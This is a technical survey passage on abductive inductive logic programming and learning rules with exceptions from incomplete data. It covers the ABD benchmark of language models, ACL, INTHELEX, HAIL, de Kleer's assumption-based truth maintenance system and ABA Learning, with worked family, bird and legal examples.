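The right criterion may also differ from one gap to the next. Bouthinon, Soldano and Ventos, in *Logical settings for concept learning from incomplete examples in First Order Logic*, distinguish values that are unknown from values that don't matter. In their example, birds are light or heavy, migratory or not, and red or green, and the hypothesis is that a bird flies if it is light or red. Suppose a heavy, migratory bird does not fly and its description omits its colour. If nobody noted the colour, the hypothesis fits, because the bird may be green. If an expert left the colour out because it makes no difference to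 whether this bird flies, the hypothesis has to be right for both colours, and it fails because it implies that the bird would fly if it were red. An empty cell in a table could mean either, so a declaration has to state which.

Bouthinon and colleagues apply the distinction to new cases. They classify a case as uncertain if a positive and a negative label are both consistent with the chosen hypothesis. A parent whose sex is not recorded would be uncertain under the father rule.

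### Putting a cost on exceptions

One response to weak rules is to penalise a rule for the unknown atoms it leaves to be settled. In the family example, the rule about height leaves three such atoms, and the rule about sex leaves only david's, since the constraint settles kathy's. ILASP looks for the program H that minimises its length, |H|, plus the penalties of the examples it fails to cover. The two father rules are equally long, so length would not separate them.

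*ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026) is a benchmark that charges for exceptions. Each problem gives a language model several small "worlds" of 9 to 12 objects, with facts about two properties, P and Q, and two relations, R and S. It also gives a default rule Θ that some of the facts may violate. For example, one default states that x has Q if x stands in relation R to something with P, unless x is abnormal. The model has to write a single formula α(x) that defines "abnormal" in such a way that the default holds in every world shown. There are three regimes, which differ in their treatment of missing facts. In a world W, α is valid if:

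```
Full        SAT(Θ[Ab ↦ α] ∧ Facts(W))
Partial     SAT(Θ[Ab ↦ α] ∧ Facts(Wᶜ))   for some completion C
Skeptical   SAT(Θ[Ab ↦ α] ∧ Facts(Wᶜ))   for every completion C
```

Θ[Ab ↦ α] is the default with α in place of "abnormal", and SAT means that the conditions can all be true at once. The full regime uses the closed-world assumption, while the other two correspond to brave and skeptical fit. Only atoms of R and S can be unknown.

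Validity alone is trivial to achieve, even in the skeptical regime, because a formula that marks every object as abnormal switches the default off. Batzoglou therefore counts the objects that α marks:

```
Full        cost = |{a : W ⊨ α(a)}|
Partial     cost = the smallest such count over the completions in which α is valid
Skeptical   cost = the largest such count over all completions
```

The gap is this cost minus a lower bound. The lower bound is the fewest exceptions that would repair the default if they could be chosen freely in each world, without a formula. The partial regime uses the completion that needs the fewest exceptions, and the skeptical regime uses the one that needs the most. There may be no single formula that reaches this bound, so the gap can overstate how far α is from the best formula.

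Suppose that P means "is a trainee", Q "holds a certificate", R "supervises" and S "mentors". Then anyone who supervises a trainee holds a certificate, unless they are abnormal. Bob is a trainee, Ann has no certificate and Cleo has one. Ann and Cleo both mentor Bob. The only unknown atom is whether Ann supervises Bob, and nobody else supervises anyone.

| Formula for "abnormal" | Partial | Skeptical |
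|---|---|---|
| nobody | valid, cost 0, gap 0 | invalid |
| anyone who mentors someone | valid, cost 2, gap 2 | valid, cost 2, gap 1 |

In the partial regime, we can assume that ann does not supervise bob, so the default needs no exception. In the skeptical regime, α must also cover the case in which she does. Marking all mentors covers that case but needlessly includes cleo. A formula that marked exactly the people who break the default would be perfect in every regime, but each problem restricts which predicates α may use.

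The benchmark has 600 problems and uses seven different defaults. The full regime has 195 of the problems, the partial regime 243 and the skeptical regime 162. Z3, a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold, checks every answer exactly, which is feasible because the worlds are so small. For the partial regime, it treats the unknown atoms as free and searches for a completion in which the default holds. For the skeptical regime, it searches for a completion in which the default fails, and α is valid if none exists.

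### What language models achieved on ABD

Batzoglou tested eleven language models in the versions available between January and March 2026. Each had one attempt per problem, without worked examples. The table gives the percentage of problems on which α was valid in all the worlds shown to the model, then in all five fresh worlds. Size is the average number of symbols in the formulas that were valid on the shown worlds, across all three regimes.

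| Model | Full | Partial | Skeptical | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 100 → 87 | 98 → 51 | 99 → 49 | 14.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 99 → 87 | 97 → 68 | 98 → 52 | 12.3 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 96 → 85 | 96 → 85 | 96 → 70 | 10.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96 → 88 | 95 → 85 | 96 → 69 | 11.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 85 → 54 | 92 → 68 | 100 → 61 | 22.0 |
| Grok 4 | 87 → 61 | 92 → 72 | 89 → 38 | 17.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 76 → 18 | 86 → 25 | 94 → 33 | 65.9 |
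| Gemini 3 | 77 → 60 | 65 → 40 | 93 → 52 | 16.6 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 60 → 58 | 73 → 66 | 83 → 71 | 11.1 |
| GPT-4o | 9 → 17 | 23 → 16 | 29 → 25 | 6.9 |
| Hermes 4 | 3 → 5 | 1 → 1 | 4 → 4 | 7.4 |

The best models almost always found a valid formula for the worlds they saw, but they marked too many exceptions. Opus 4.6 had an average gap of 1.05 per world. This is a large excess because the selection criteria for the worlds imply a lower bound of only one or two exceptions per world. It is still far less than marking every object would produce.

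Batzoglou concludes that on fresh worlds the main problem in the full and partial regimes is excess exceptions, while in the skeptical regime it is loss of validity. Among the Opus 4.6 formulas that stayed valid, the gap rose by 1.34 exceptions per world in the full regime and 0.92 in the partial one, but by only 0.25 in the skeptical one. The validity figures for DeepSeek Reasoner and Grok 4.1 Fast also support the conclusion, since their formulas lose validity far more often in the skeptical regime than in the partial one. The validity figures for Opus 4.6 don't, because it loses about half its valid formulas in both. The comparison can't isolate the effect of requiring validity in every completion, because the skeptical problems also show six worlds on average instead of eight or nine, and two of the seven defaults occur only in them.

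The fresh and shown worlds come from the same generator and pass the same checks on individual worlds. But for the shown worlds, Batzoglou also assembled a pool of simple rival formulas, some taken from earlier model outputs, and added worlds that made these rivals invalid or made them score poorly. The fresh worlds did not go through this step, so they are not an i.i.d. test set, meaning one drawn independently from the same distribution as the shown worlds. A crude formula can therefore do better on the fresh worlds than on the shown ones, as GPT-4o's did in the full regime. The sharp drops for other models can't be due to a harder selection of fresh worlds, but the size of these drops does not estimate the drop that an i.i.d. test would show.

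Longer formulas were less likely to stay valid on fresh worlds. Among the formulas Opus 4.6 wrote that were valid on the shown worlds of skeptical problems, 73% of those with fewer than 15 symbols were also valid on the fresh worlds, compared with 26% of those with 15 to 29 symbols and 10% of longer ones. Hard problems may need longer formulas, which would explain part of this difference. But when Batzoglou compared valid formulas from different models on the same problems, 85% of those no longer than the reference formula stayed valid, compared with 28% of longer ones.

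GPT-5.4 had the smallest gap on the shown worlds, 0.42, and by far the longest formulas. Only 28.5% of its valid formulas remained valid on the fresh worlds. In worlds this small, a long formula can pick out the few objects that need an exception by listing their peculiarities, which may not recur in other worlds. Penalising exceptions rules out the trivial formula that marks everything, but it favours this kind of memorising unless length is penalised too.

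## Learning rules with permitted assumptions

Abductive learners change what it means for a rule to cover an example. Standard ILP uses deductive coverage, where an example e must follow from the candidate rules H and the background knowledge B alone. Under abductive coverage, H covers e if there is a permitted set of assumptions Δ such that B ∪ H ∪ Δ ⊨ e and the constraints hold.

Abductive concept learning (ACL), the framework of Kakas and Riguzzi, requires that the learned rules cover no negative example under any permitted assumptions. To meet this requirement, it first learns rules that need to exclude the negative examples only under some permitted assumptions. It then learns constraints that forbid the assumptions under which the rules would cover a negative example.

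### Learning the father rule in two phases

*ACL for learning abductive theories*, a web page of the ACL project, shows the input and output of a run on the family data. The user declares male and female abducible, supplies no constraints, and lists ten conditions that a rule may contain, including parent(X, Y), male(X) and male(Y). According to *ACL for learning from Incomplete Information*, users should declare a predicate abducible whenever their information about it is incomplete.

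The first phase is a top-down search. It starts from a rule without conditions, adds conditions one at a time and keeps only the most promising candidates, five in this run. An abductive proof procedure tests each candidate on the examples. The search can reach the natural rule in these steps:

1. The rule without conditions, "everyone is everyone's father", covers both positive examples and all four negative ones.
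2. Adding parent(X, Y) excludes three of the negative examples, because the data contain no such parents and the learner may not assume any. It still covers father(kathy, ellen).
3. Adding male(X) leaves father(john, mary) covered, since john's sex is on record. To cover father(david, steve), the procedure assumes male(david).
4. To keep father(kathy, ellen) out, the procedure assumes that kathy is not male.

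The output file contains the rule and lists each assumption next to the example that required it. *The ACL Learning Framework* gives the last assumption as "not female" instead of "not male". That must be a mistake, because female(kathy) is a recorded fact.

After the first phase, kathy's exclusion still rests on an assumption. The second phase uses ICL, a system that learns constraints from sets of facts labelled acceptable or unacceptable. The recorded facts together with male(david) are acceptable, and the recorded facts together with male(kathy) are not. ICL looks for a constraint that the first set satisfies and the second violates, and finds the constraint that nobody is both male and female. ACL thus learns a general constraint that the programmer would otherwise have had to write. The constraint is correct, but the data support it only weakly, because it comes from one negative example.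 A constraint that no parent of ellen is male would separate the two sets equally well.

### One set of assumptions for all examples

The first phase of ACL requires a single Δ that covers all the positive examples and excludes all the negative ones. Testing examples one at a time can miss a conflict, as it can in brave induction. Suppose that david has a second child, lisa, and that somebody wrongly lists father(david, lisa) as a negative example. A learner that tests examples separately assumes that david is male when it tests steve's example and that he is not male when it tests lisa's. The natural rule then passes every test, although the two assumptions contradict each other. A joint test fails, which alerts the user to a problem in the rule or the labels.

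The same problem arises between rules when a system learns several predicates at once. *Learning Multiple Predicates* (Lamma and Riguzzi, 1998) uses abduction to deal with it. M-ACL, the version of ACL for this task, treats the predicates to be learned as abducible. An assumption made while learning one predicate becomes an extra training example for another. If a new rule contradicts an earlier assumption, M-ACL withdraws the rules responsible.

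*Learning Multiple Predicates with M-ACL* shows this in a run that learns ancestor and father together, for people called a, b, c and d. Person a is a parent of b, and b is a parent of c. The output file points to the following sequence:

1. M-ACL learns that parents are ancestors.
2. It learns that a male ancestor is a father. To avoid making a the father of his grandchild c, it assumes that a is not an ancestor of c.
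3. It learns that a parent of an ancestor is also an ancestor. This makes a an ancestor of c, which contradicts the assumption.
4. It withdraws the rule from step 2 and learns that a male parent is a father.

Each rule worked when M-ACL learned it. Without the stored assumption, the conflict between the rules from steps 2 and 3 would have gone undetected. Readers can also see in the file which rule M-ACL withdrew.

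### INTHELEX and constraints learned from absence

ACL has all its examples from the start, whereas INTHELEX, developed at the University of Bari, receives them one at a time and keeps a current set of rules. *Inference of abduction theories for handling incompleteness in first-order learning* (Esposito, Ferilli and colleagues, 2006) describes how it processes a new example. If the current rules classify the example wrongly, INTHELEX looks for a minimal set of assumptions that would correct the result. These assumptions must be consistent with the constraints and with all its earlier assumptions. If it finds such a set, it stores the assumptions with the example. It changes the rules only if the search fails.

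This procedure keeps all assumptions consistent, but the result can depend on the order of the examples, because the algorithm that Esposito and colleagues give has no step for withdrawing an earlier assumption. If INTHELEX wrongly assumes early on that david is male, and a later example requires him to be female, it will change a rule instead of the faulty assumption.

INTHELEX can also generate its own declaration. Esposito and colleagues argue that people often struggle to write one, because the data may come from a third party or the subject expert may not know the formal language. Experts also forget constraints. The automatic method makes every predicate abducible unless the theory already defines it. To find constraints, it generates combinations of properties and relations and turns each one that never occurs in the data into a constraint.

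Ferilli, Basile and colleagues (2005), in *Automatic Induction of Abduction and Abstraction Theories from Observations*, demonstrate the method on a small arrangement of shapes. Each shape is a block or a line, low, medium or high, and narrow or wide. The data describe five of them:

| Shape | Kind | Height | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| b | line | medium | narrow |
| c | block | high | wide |
| d | line | low | wide |
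| e | block | medium | wide |
| f | block | medium | wide |

The seven properties form 21 pairs, ten of which never occur together. Five of the resulting constraints follow from the meanings of the words, such as that nothing is both narrow and wide. The other five hold only by chance in a small sample: no block is low, no block is narrow, no line is high, nothing low is narrow and nothing high is narrow. If a new block has no recorded width, INTHELEX is not allowed to assume that it is narrow, even though a block could be narrow.

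Ferilli and colleagues acknowledge that a missing combination only suggests a constraint, and they assume that the observations are varied enough. That assumption is hardest to defend when data have gaps. Two properties may never appear together because they exclude each other or because nobody recorded both for the same object, and the method cannot distinguish these cases. Someone who knows what blocks are has to delete the five accidental constraints by hand, though this could take only a minute.

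### Results on data with deleted facts

Ferilli, Esposito and colleagues tested INTHELEX with constraints that the system had learned in this way, in *An Abduction framework for Handling Incompleteness in First-Order Learning*. The main experiment used a larger family dataset, with 36 positive and 200 negative examples of father and 742 facts about other relationships. They deleted growing shares of the facts at random, five times for each share, and measured accuracy by cross-validation. They also give figures for ACL1, the first phase of ACL, and for mFOIL, a learner without abduction that tolerates incomplete data. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

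| Facts kept | INTHELEX without abduction | INTHELEX with abduction | ACL1 | mFOIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 90% | 96.3 | 99.2 | 100 | 99.2 |
| 80% | 96.3 | 100 | 99.6 | 98.4 |
| 70% | 93.8 | 100 | 100 | 97.5 |
| 60% | 92.1 | 100 | 100 | 98.4 |
| 50% | 92.2 | 100 | 97.2 | 98.4 |
| 40% | 90.9 | 98.8 | 97.6 | 95.1 |

Labelling every pair "not father" would be right for 200 of the 236 examples, or about 85%. With 40% of the facts left, INTHELEX scores only six points above that baseline without abduction and 14 points above it with abduction. The advantage over mFOIL is much smaller, and with 50% of the facts left, mFOIL did better than ACL1. The table therefore shows that abduction helped INTHELEX a great deal, but it is weaker evidence that a learner needs abduction to cope with missing facts.

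The data also made the task easier than most real records would. The 742 facts include sons, daughters and mothers, so when one fact is deleted, another often carries the same information. If the record of david as steve's parent is deleted, steve may still appear as david's son. Ferilli and colleagues also deleted facts at random, so a fact's chance of being deleted did not depend on its content.

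In a second experiment, the task was to identify Democrats in the US Congress from their votes on 16 issues. The gaps were in the original data. Abduction raised accuracy from 93.3% to 96.8% and reduced the average number of rule revisions from 26.9 to 19.2, but it increased the running time from 30 to 41 seconds.

A third experiment used a logic circuit with six input bits. Ferilli and colleagues removed three bits from 12 randomly chosen inputs out of the 64 possible. Accuracy was 99.4% without abduction and 99.2% with it. With abduction, INTHELEX memorised fewer examples that its rules could not handle, listing 0.4 individual exceptions on average instead of about two.

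The 2005 paper reports a test on the layout of scientific papers, with 8% of the facts removed from each description. Over 33 random splits of the data, abduction raised average accuracy from 96.2% to 99.3%, but the average runtime rose from 5 to 40 seconds. Checking constraints took much of the extra time. When INTHELEX grouped mutually exclusive properties into types, it had fewer constraints to check, and the runtime fell to 24 seconds with an accuracy of 98.8%.

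These figures don't measure whether the assumed facts were true. An assumption only has to produce the right label for its example, and a false one can do that. Ferilli and colleagues nevertheless infer from the results on scientific papers that INTHELEX completed the damaged descriptions correctly. In the experiments with deleted facts, the experimenters could have compared the assumptions with the original descriptions, which would have been more informative for an auditor than another point of accuracy.

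### Assuming instances of the concept to be learned

In the family data, the examples are instances of the relation to be learned. In other tasks, the examples show only the effects of the concept to be learned. With the three tired academics, for instance, the learner has to infer who is poor from who is sad. *Scalable Nonobservational Predicate Learning in ASP* (2021) calls the first kind of task observational predicate learning and the second non-observational predicate learning. Many early ILP systems could handle only observational tasks.

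Hybrid Abductive Inductive Learning (HAIL) handles the second kind in three phases. For the academics, they are:

1. In the abductive phase, HAIL assumes atoms of the unobserved predicate that would explain the observations. Ale and kr are sad, so it assumes poor(ale) and poor(kr).
2. In the deductive phase, it collects the facts that the background knowledge entails about the people in each assumption. It uses them as conditions, which gives a set of rules without variables, called the Kernel Set:

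```
poor(ale) if lecturer(ale) and tired(ale)
poor(kr)  if lecturer(kr) and tired(kr)
```

3. In the inductive phase, it looks for a short set of general rules from which the Kernel Set can be obtained by filling in names and adding conditions. "Everyone is poor" and "the tired are poor" both fail, because they would make oli sad. "Lecturers are poor" succeeds.

The Kernel Set limits the search in the third phase, since the final rules may only use conditions that appear in it. It can also contain rules for several predicates, so HAIL can learn more than one rule from a single observation.

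HAIL works on programs without negation. XHAIL, which Ray introduced in *Nonmonotonic abductive inductive learning* (2009), extends the method to negation as failure. Ray applied it to a model of a process in which a condition persists unless some event ends it.

In ACL, male(david) remains an assumption after learning, whereas in HAIL, poor(ale) then follows from the learned rule and the fact that ale is a lecturer. HAIL's final program therefore contains no assumptions, although every instance of "poor" used to learn the rule was assumed. An auditor who sees only that program could mistake "lecturers are poor" for a generalisation from observed cases.

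The later paper *Scalable Nonobservational Predicate Learning in ASP* describes a general method for extending a system for observational tasks to non-observational ones. Applying it to FastLAS, a learner built for speed, produced FastNonOPL. This system was significantly faster than others that learn answer set programs for non-observational tasks, and in many cases more accurate.

### Rules as assumptions

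Abduction has a second use in ILP that has nothing to do with missing facts. Corapi, Russo and Lupu (2010) turned the search for rules itself into an abductive problem by encoding candidate rules as abducible atoms. A simplified version for the family data looks like this:

```
father(X, Y) if parent(X, Y) and use(1)
father(X, Y) if parent(X, Y) and male(X) and use(2)
father(X, Y) if parent(X, Y) and male(Y) and use(3)
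```

The atom use(2) switches on the second rule. If use is abducible, an ordinary abductive proof procedure can look for a set of atoms under which the positive examples follow and the negative ones do not. The atoms in the answer specify the hypothesis. The actual encoding lets the procedure choose from the permitted conditions one at a time, so the encoding doesn't list every rule. XHAIL's inductive phase also selects conditions this way.

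Both uses can occur in the same answer. If both use and male are abducible, one solution for the family data is {use(2), male(david)}. The first atom is a choice of rule, which nobody can look up in a register, while the second is a claim about a person that may be true or false. A list that mixes the two can mislead an auditor, because a system that encodes its rules as abducibles will report "assumptions" even when the data have no gaps. A penalty on use atoms favours short hypotheses, whereas a penalty on atoms such as male(david) favours hypotheses that depend less on unrecorded facts.

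### Rules with exceptions

An assumption can also stand for the absence of an exception. LAP, by Lamma and colleagues, was an early learner with abductive coverage. It can learn from incomplete knowledge and integrity constraints, and the rules it learns can be recursive or have exceptions.

Kakas and Michael explain exceptions with a bag of beans. All the beans drawn so far are white, and then a black one appears. The rule "all beans in this bag are white" is now false. The learner can replace it with "all normal beans in this bag are white" and make "normal" abducible. It then assumes that a new bean is normal and predicts white. It treats the black bean as an exception and explains it by assuming that it is not normal.

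At this stage no bean can contradict the rule, because any bean of the wrong colour counts as abnormal. The rule can be tested once the learner finds out which beans are abnormal, such as small ones. The prediction for a small bean then changes, and a small white bean would be evidence against the theory.

ABA Learning, a current line of work, builds this pattern into the form of the rules. It starts from an assumption-based argumentation framework and examples, and learns a larger framework, in which "normal" would be an assumption and "abnormal" its contrary. *Greedy ABA Learning for Case-Based Reasoning* (De Angelis, Proietti and Toni, 2025) proves that one version of the method corresponds exactly to an existing approach that decides new cases by arguing from past ones. The paper's method also works when past cases conflict, which matters for noisy records. By contrast, under the standard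 definition of ILP, two identical cases with opposite outcomes leave the learner with no solution.

### When an assumption can excuse any rule

The beans, like the earlier rule about tall parents, illustrate a general objection: if a learner may assume whatever a rule needs, then a bad rule can cover anything. Such a rule is possible even with the conditions that the ACL run permitted. The third rule in the encoding above is

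```
father(X, Y) if parent(X, Y) and male(Y)
```

Under this rule, every parent of a son is a father and nobody is the father of a daughter. The data don't include the sex of mary, steve or ellen, so a learner can make the rule fit every example by assuming that mary and steve are male and ellen is not. Both conditions are on the run's list of ten, so its declaration does not exclude the rule.

Constraints are the usual defence, but the constraint that no one is both male and female doesn't help, because the data records no child as female. Learning a constraint from the assumptions makes the problem worse. The second phase of ACL would look for a constraint that allows male(mary) and male(steve) and forbids male(ellen). If constraints may mention parents, "no woman has a son" would qualify. The false rule and this false constraint together satisfy the full definition of ACL. A constraint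 learned from the assumptions that the rule needed can't independently check them; that takes a constraint from another source, such as an expert or other data.

Minimality works better in this case. The natural rule needs one assumption to cover the positive examples, and the rule about sons needs two. A learner can build this into its score by giving a positive example less weight if the rule covers it only with the help of an assumption. Suppose such an example counts k instead of 1, and each negative example that the rule covers subtracts 1:

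| Rule | Score | k = 0 | k = 0.5 | k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every parent is a father | 2 − 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Male parents are fathers | 1 + k | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Parents of sons are fathers | 2k | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The natural rule scores better than every other rule when k is strictly between 0 and 1. At k = 0, where assumptions have no weight, it ties with "every parent is a father", as it did under the closed-world assumption. At k = 1, where assumptions count as much as records, it ties with the rule about sons.

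Such a penalty has the same drawback as counting assumptions in the warehouse example, because it favours rules whose conditions happen to be recorded. In a hospital, for instance, an undocumented allergy might cause most bad reactions to a drug, while every file records the patient's ward. A rule about the ward would need no assumptions, so it could score higher than a rule about the allergy even if it fitted fewer cases. Choosing k well requires estimating how likely the assumptions are to be true, and the recorded values can provide that estimate only if they resemble the missing values.

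The objection is most serious for a system that tries assumptions before it changes its rules, as INTHELEX does. If such a system started with the rule about sons, it would accept each new father of a daughter by assuming that the child was male, as long as the child's sex was unrecorded. No such example would force a change to the rule, and its accuracy on the training data would be perfect. The problem would still be visible in the stored assumptions, which would contain a long list of supposed sons. In the family data, finding out whether mary is male would be enough to reject the rule.

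## Revising rules when evidence conflicts

Suppose that a new record lists david as female. The learner had assumed male(david) so that the rule that fathers are male parents would cover the positive example father(david, steve). The constraint that nobody is both male and female now excludes that assumption, and without it the rule fails to cover the example. The new record, the example's label, the constraint, and the rule therefore conflict, and giving up any one of them restores consistency. A learner that revises the rule can either replace it or add an exception to it.

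| Repair | Result |
|---|---|
| Doubt the record | david stays male by assumption |
| Doubt the label | david is steve's parent but not his father |
| Add an exception | father(david, steve) becomes a separate fact, and the rule covers everyone else |
| Change the rule | "Parents of sons are fathers" fits if mary and steve are male and ellen is not |
| Drop the constraint | david can be both male and female, but so can kathy |

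Each repair is minimal, meaning that no part of it would be enough on its own. All five, including the false rule about sons, restore consistency with one change, so neither consistency nor the number of changes can decide between them. Choosing well requires knowledge from outside the data. A clerk may have mistyped the record or the label, or a trans woman may be on file as her child's father, in which case both entries are correct and the rule needs an exception.

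Sometimes the system can resolve a conflict by withdrawing an assumption. If a thermometer reading rules out a low temperature in the *E. coli* example, the system can switch to the explanation with medium levels of glucose and lactose without changing any rule or record.

Learning systems often hard-code the order in which they try repairs. INTHELEX looks for new assumptions before it changes a rule, while M-ACL withdraws a rule that depends on a refuted assumption. RUTH and FORTE, two systems from the 1990s, were designed mainly for revision. They started from an existing set of rules and searched for additions and deletions that would make it fit the examples.

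### Recording what each conclusion depends on

To repair a contradiction, a system has to identify the assumptions that led to it. A truth maintenance system tracks them by recording every inference a reasoning program makes. Early versions maintained a single consistent set of beliefs and gave up an assumption whenever a contradiction arose. A later version, which de Kleer described in *An Assumption-based TMS* (1986), keeps all the alternatives at once.

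It gives each conclusion a label, which is a list of environments. An environment is a set of assumptions from which the conclusion follows. Every label has four properties:

- it is consistent, because no environment in it leads to a contradiction;
- it is sound, because the conclusion follows from each environment;
- it is complete, because every consistent set of assumptions that yields the conclusion contains one of the environments;
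- it is minimal, because no environment contains another.

When a set of assumptions leads to a contradiction, the system records that set as a nogood and removes every environment that contains it from every label.

One of de Kleer's examples has five assumptions, A to E, and the nogood {A, B, E}. The equation x + y = 1 has the label {{A, B}, {B, C, D}}, and x = 1 has the label {{A, C}, {D, E}}. The reasoning program infers y = 0 from the two equations. To compute the label of y = 0, the system combines each environment of the first equation with each environment of the second:

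| For x + y = 1 | For x = 1 | Combined | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | {A, C} | {A, B, C} | yes |
| {A, B} | {D, E} | {A, B, D, E} | no, it contains the nogood {A, B, E} |
| {B, C, D} | {A, C} | {A, B, C, D} | no, it contains {A, B, C} |
| {B, C, D} | {D, E} | {B, C, D, E} | yes |

The label of y = 0 is {{A, B, C}, {B, C, D, E}}. To withdraw A, the program records {A} as a nogood. This removes the first environment, but y = 0 still holds because of the second. Withdrawing B removes both environments and leaves the label empty, so y = 0 has no support, though it is not thereby false. A user can also test a withdrawal without making it permanent, by choosing a set of assumptions to keep and checking whether it contains one of the environments.

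In this system, a contradiction removes support only from conclusions that depend on the conflicting assumptions together, whereas in classical logic everything follows from a contradiction. Suppose A supports b, C supports d, and A and C together support e. If b and d contradict each other, the system records the nogood {A, C}. Only e loses its support, while b still holds under A and d under C. The system does not choose between A and C, and it can still draw conclusions from each of them separately.

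Further evidence can narrow the choice of repair, because a repair has to remove at least one member of every nogood. If the four conflicting statements about david count as assumptions, they form one nogood. If another positive label lists david as the father of a second child, lisa, this creates a second nogood, with lisa's label in place of steve's. Giving up any one of the record, the constraint or the rule still resolves both conflicts, but doubting the labels now means doubting two of them. Doubting the record is therefore easier to defend than doubting the labels, provided that the labels come from independent sources, since a second label that a clerk copied from the same form as the first adds no evidence.

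De Kleer considered the system practical even with 1,000 assumptions, because most problems involve only a tiny share of the possible environments. Labels can still grow very large on some problems. Deleting an inference also takes a lot of computation, because it may invalidate a nogood and so affect every label. De Kleer therefore advises adding an extra assumption to any inference that might later need to be withdrawn, so that contradicting the assumption withdraws the inference.

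### Learning an exception

ABA Learning adds assumptions to rules for a similar purpose: a rule gives way whenever the contrary of its assumption holds. De Angelis, Proietti and Toni (2026), in *X-ABALearn*, generalise this method, which Proietti and Toni first proposed, and illustrate it with a legal case:

```
Rules:      convicted(X) if witness_against(X, Y) and reliable(Y)
            reliable(X) if person(X) and not unreliable(X)
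            unreliable(X) if person(X) and not reliable(X)

Facts:      witness_against(mary, alex)    witness_against(david, carol)
            witness_against(john, carol)   witness_against(frank, ella)
            trustworthy(alex)   trustworthy(carol)   trustworthy(ella)
            caught_in_the_act(bob)         inadmissible(alex)

Positive examples:  convicted(bob), convicted(david), convicted(john)
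Negative example:   convicted(mary)
```

Everyone in the example is a person. The first of the facts means that alex is a witness against mary, and the last means that his testimony was obtained unlawfully, for instance by coercion. The two rules about reliability attack each other. Under the grounded semantics, which accepts only what it can defend starting from unattacked arguments, nobody is therefore reliable or unreliable, and the rules convict no one. The learner can proceed as follows:

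1. Rote learning adds facts that make the examples come out right. Here these are convicted(bob) and reliable(carol), together with reliable(ella), which no example needs.
2. Folding replaces a name with a property that the named person has. Bob was caught in the act, so convicted(bob) becomes "convicted(X) if caught_in_the_act(X)". Similarly, reliable(carol) becomes "reliable(X) if trustworthy(X)". But alex is trustworthy too, so the rules now wrongly convict mary.
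3. Assumption introduction weakens the second rule to "reliable(X) if trustworthy(X) and no_objection(X)". The new assumption has the contrary objection(X).
4. Rote learning adds the fact objection(alex), which defeats the assumption for alex and clears mary.
5. Fact deletion removes reliable(ella), since the examples come out right without it.
6. Folding turns objection(alex) into a general rule, because alex's testimony is inadmissible.

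The names no_objection and objection replace the symbols in the paper. The learned rules are:

```
convicted(X) if caught_in_the_act(X)
reliable(X) if trustworthy(X) and no_objection(X)
objection(X) if inadmissible(X)
```

They also convict frank, who had no label, because ella is trustworthy and nothing counts against her testimony.

The exception is sensible, but it comes from one witness. If the file had also shown that only alex lived in another town, folding could have produced an exception for out-of-town witnesses that fitted the examples equally well. The earlier paper *Learning Brave Assumption-Based Argumentation Frameworks via ASP* (De Angelis, Proietti and Toni, 2024) calls this freedom in folding the most critical issue with the method.

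*Abnormal Predicates* (Khan and Belle, 2025) gathers exceptions in a single predicate, and this last folding step affects predictions for new cases. The program first learns that birds fly unless they are penguins, ostriches or dodos. It then lists the individual exceptions as facts such as ab_bird(1) and learns that birds fly unless they are in ab_bird. The final rule is shorter and has no counterexamples in the data, but all the information about flightless birds is now in the list. A new penguin would not be in the list, so the program would predict that it flies. Khan and Belle also propose rules such as "penguins are abnormal", which would prevent this error.

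X-ABALearn can make only some of the possible repairs for david. It keeps every background rule and treats every label as correct, so it responds to a conflict by adding rules and exceptions. The 2024 paper suggests allowing exceptions to background rules too, by giving each rule an assumption, but leaves this for future work.

### Soundness, termination and failure

De Angelis and colleagues prove that the initial rote learning step fails only if the problem has no solution. They also prove that, after any folding step, adding a new assumption and a suitable list of exceptions will restore a solution.

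The complete algorithm always stops if folding returns rules that name no individuals and have a limited size. If it stops with success, the learned rules fit the examples under the chosen semantics and name no individuals. This soundness result concerns the fit to the given examples and background knowledge, so it would also hold for the exception about out-of-town witnesses.

The algorithm can also fail when a solution exists. To avoid an endless chain of exceptions to exceptions, it reuses an existing assumption when a new rule has the same conditions as an earlier one. If the reused assumption does not work, that attempt fails, even though a new assumption might have succeeded. The 2024 paper describes a variant for stable semantics that keeps a memorised fact whenever every attempt to generalise it has failed. This variant finds a solution whenever one exists, but the result may name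 individuals, so it may not apply to new cases.

### How the semantics changes the predictions

An argumentation semantics defines which sets of arguments are acceptable. X-ABALearn works with five semantics, all of which require that an acceptable set not attack itself.

| Semantics | Further condition on the set |
|---|---|
| Admissible | it attacks every set that attacks it |
| Complete | it is admissible and contains every argument it defends |
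| Grounded | it is the smallest complete set |
| Preferred | it is admissible and no larger admissible set contains it |
| Stable | it attacks every argument outside it |

A solution must have an acceptable set that contains all the positive examples and none of the negative ones, which is a form of brave fit. The grounded semantics gives only one acceptable set, so a solution that fits the examples in some acceptable set also fits them in every one.

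In the legal case, X-ABALearn learns the exception for inadmissible testimony only under the grounded semantics. Under the other four, it stops after learning that people caught in the act are convicted, because the original rules already allow an acceptable set in which carol is reliable and alex is not, and one such set is enough. In other acceptable sets, mary is convicted and david and john are acquitted. For a new defendant, X-ABALearn predicts a conviction if some acceptable set contains it and agrees with all the examples. Suppose the only witness against her is trustworthy but gave inadmissible testimony. She is not convicted under the rules learned with the grounded semantics, but she is under those learned with the other four.

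A second example has two ordinary birds, b1 and b2, two penguins, p1 and p2, and two superpenguins, sp1 and sp2. Superpenguins are penguins, and penguins are birds. The learner sees that b1 and sp1 fly and that p1 does not. Under the grounded semantics, it learns three levels of rules:

```
flies(X) if bird(X) and normal_bird(X)
abnormal_bird(X) if penguin(X) and normal_penguin(X)
abnormal_penguin(X) if superpenguin(X)
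```

These rules correctly predict that b2 and sp2 fly and that p2 does not. Under the admissible semantics, the learner stops after the first rule and predicts that p2 flies. An admissible set may leave out arguments that it could defend, so it can satisfy the negative example by omitting the argument that p1 flies. The rules then do not distinguish penguins from other birds. The paper also lists p1 among the predicted fliers, but this must be a mistake, because its definition of a prediction excludes negative examples.

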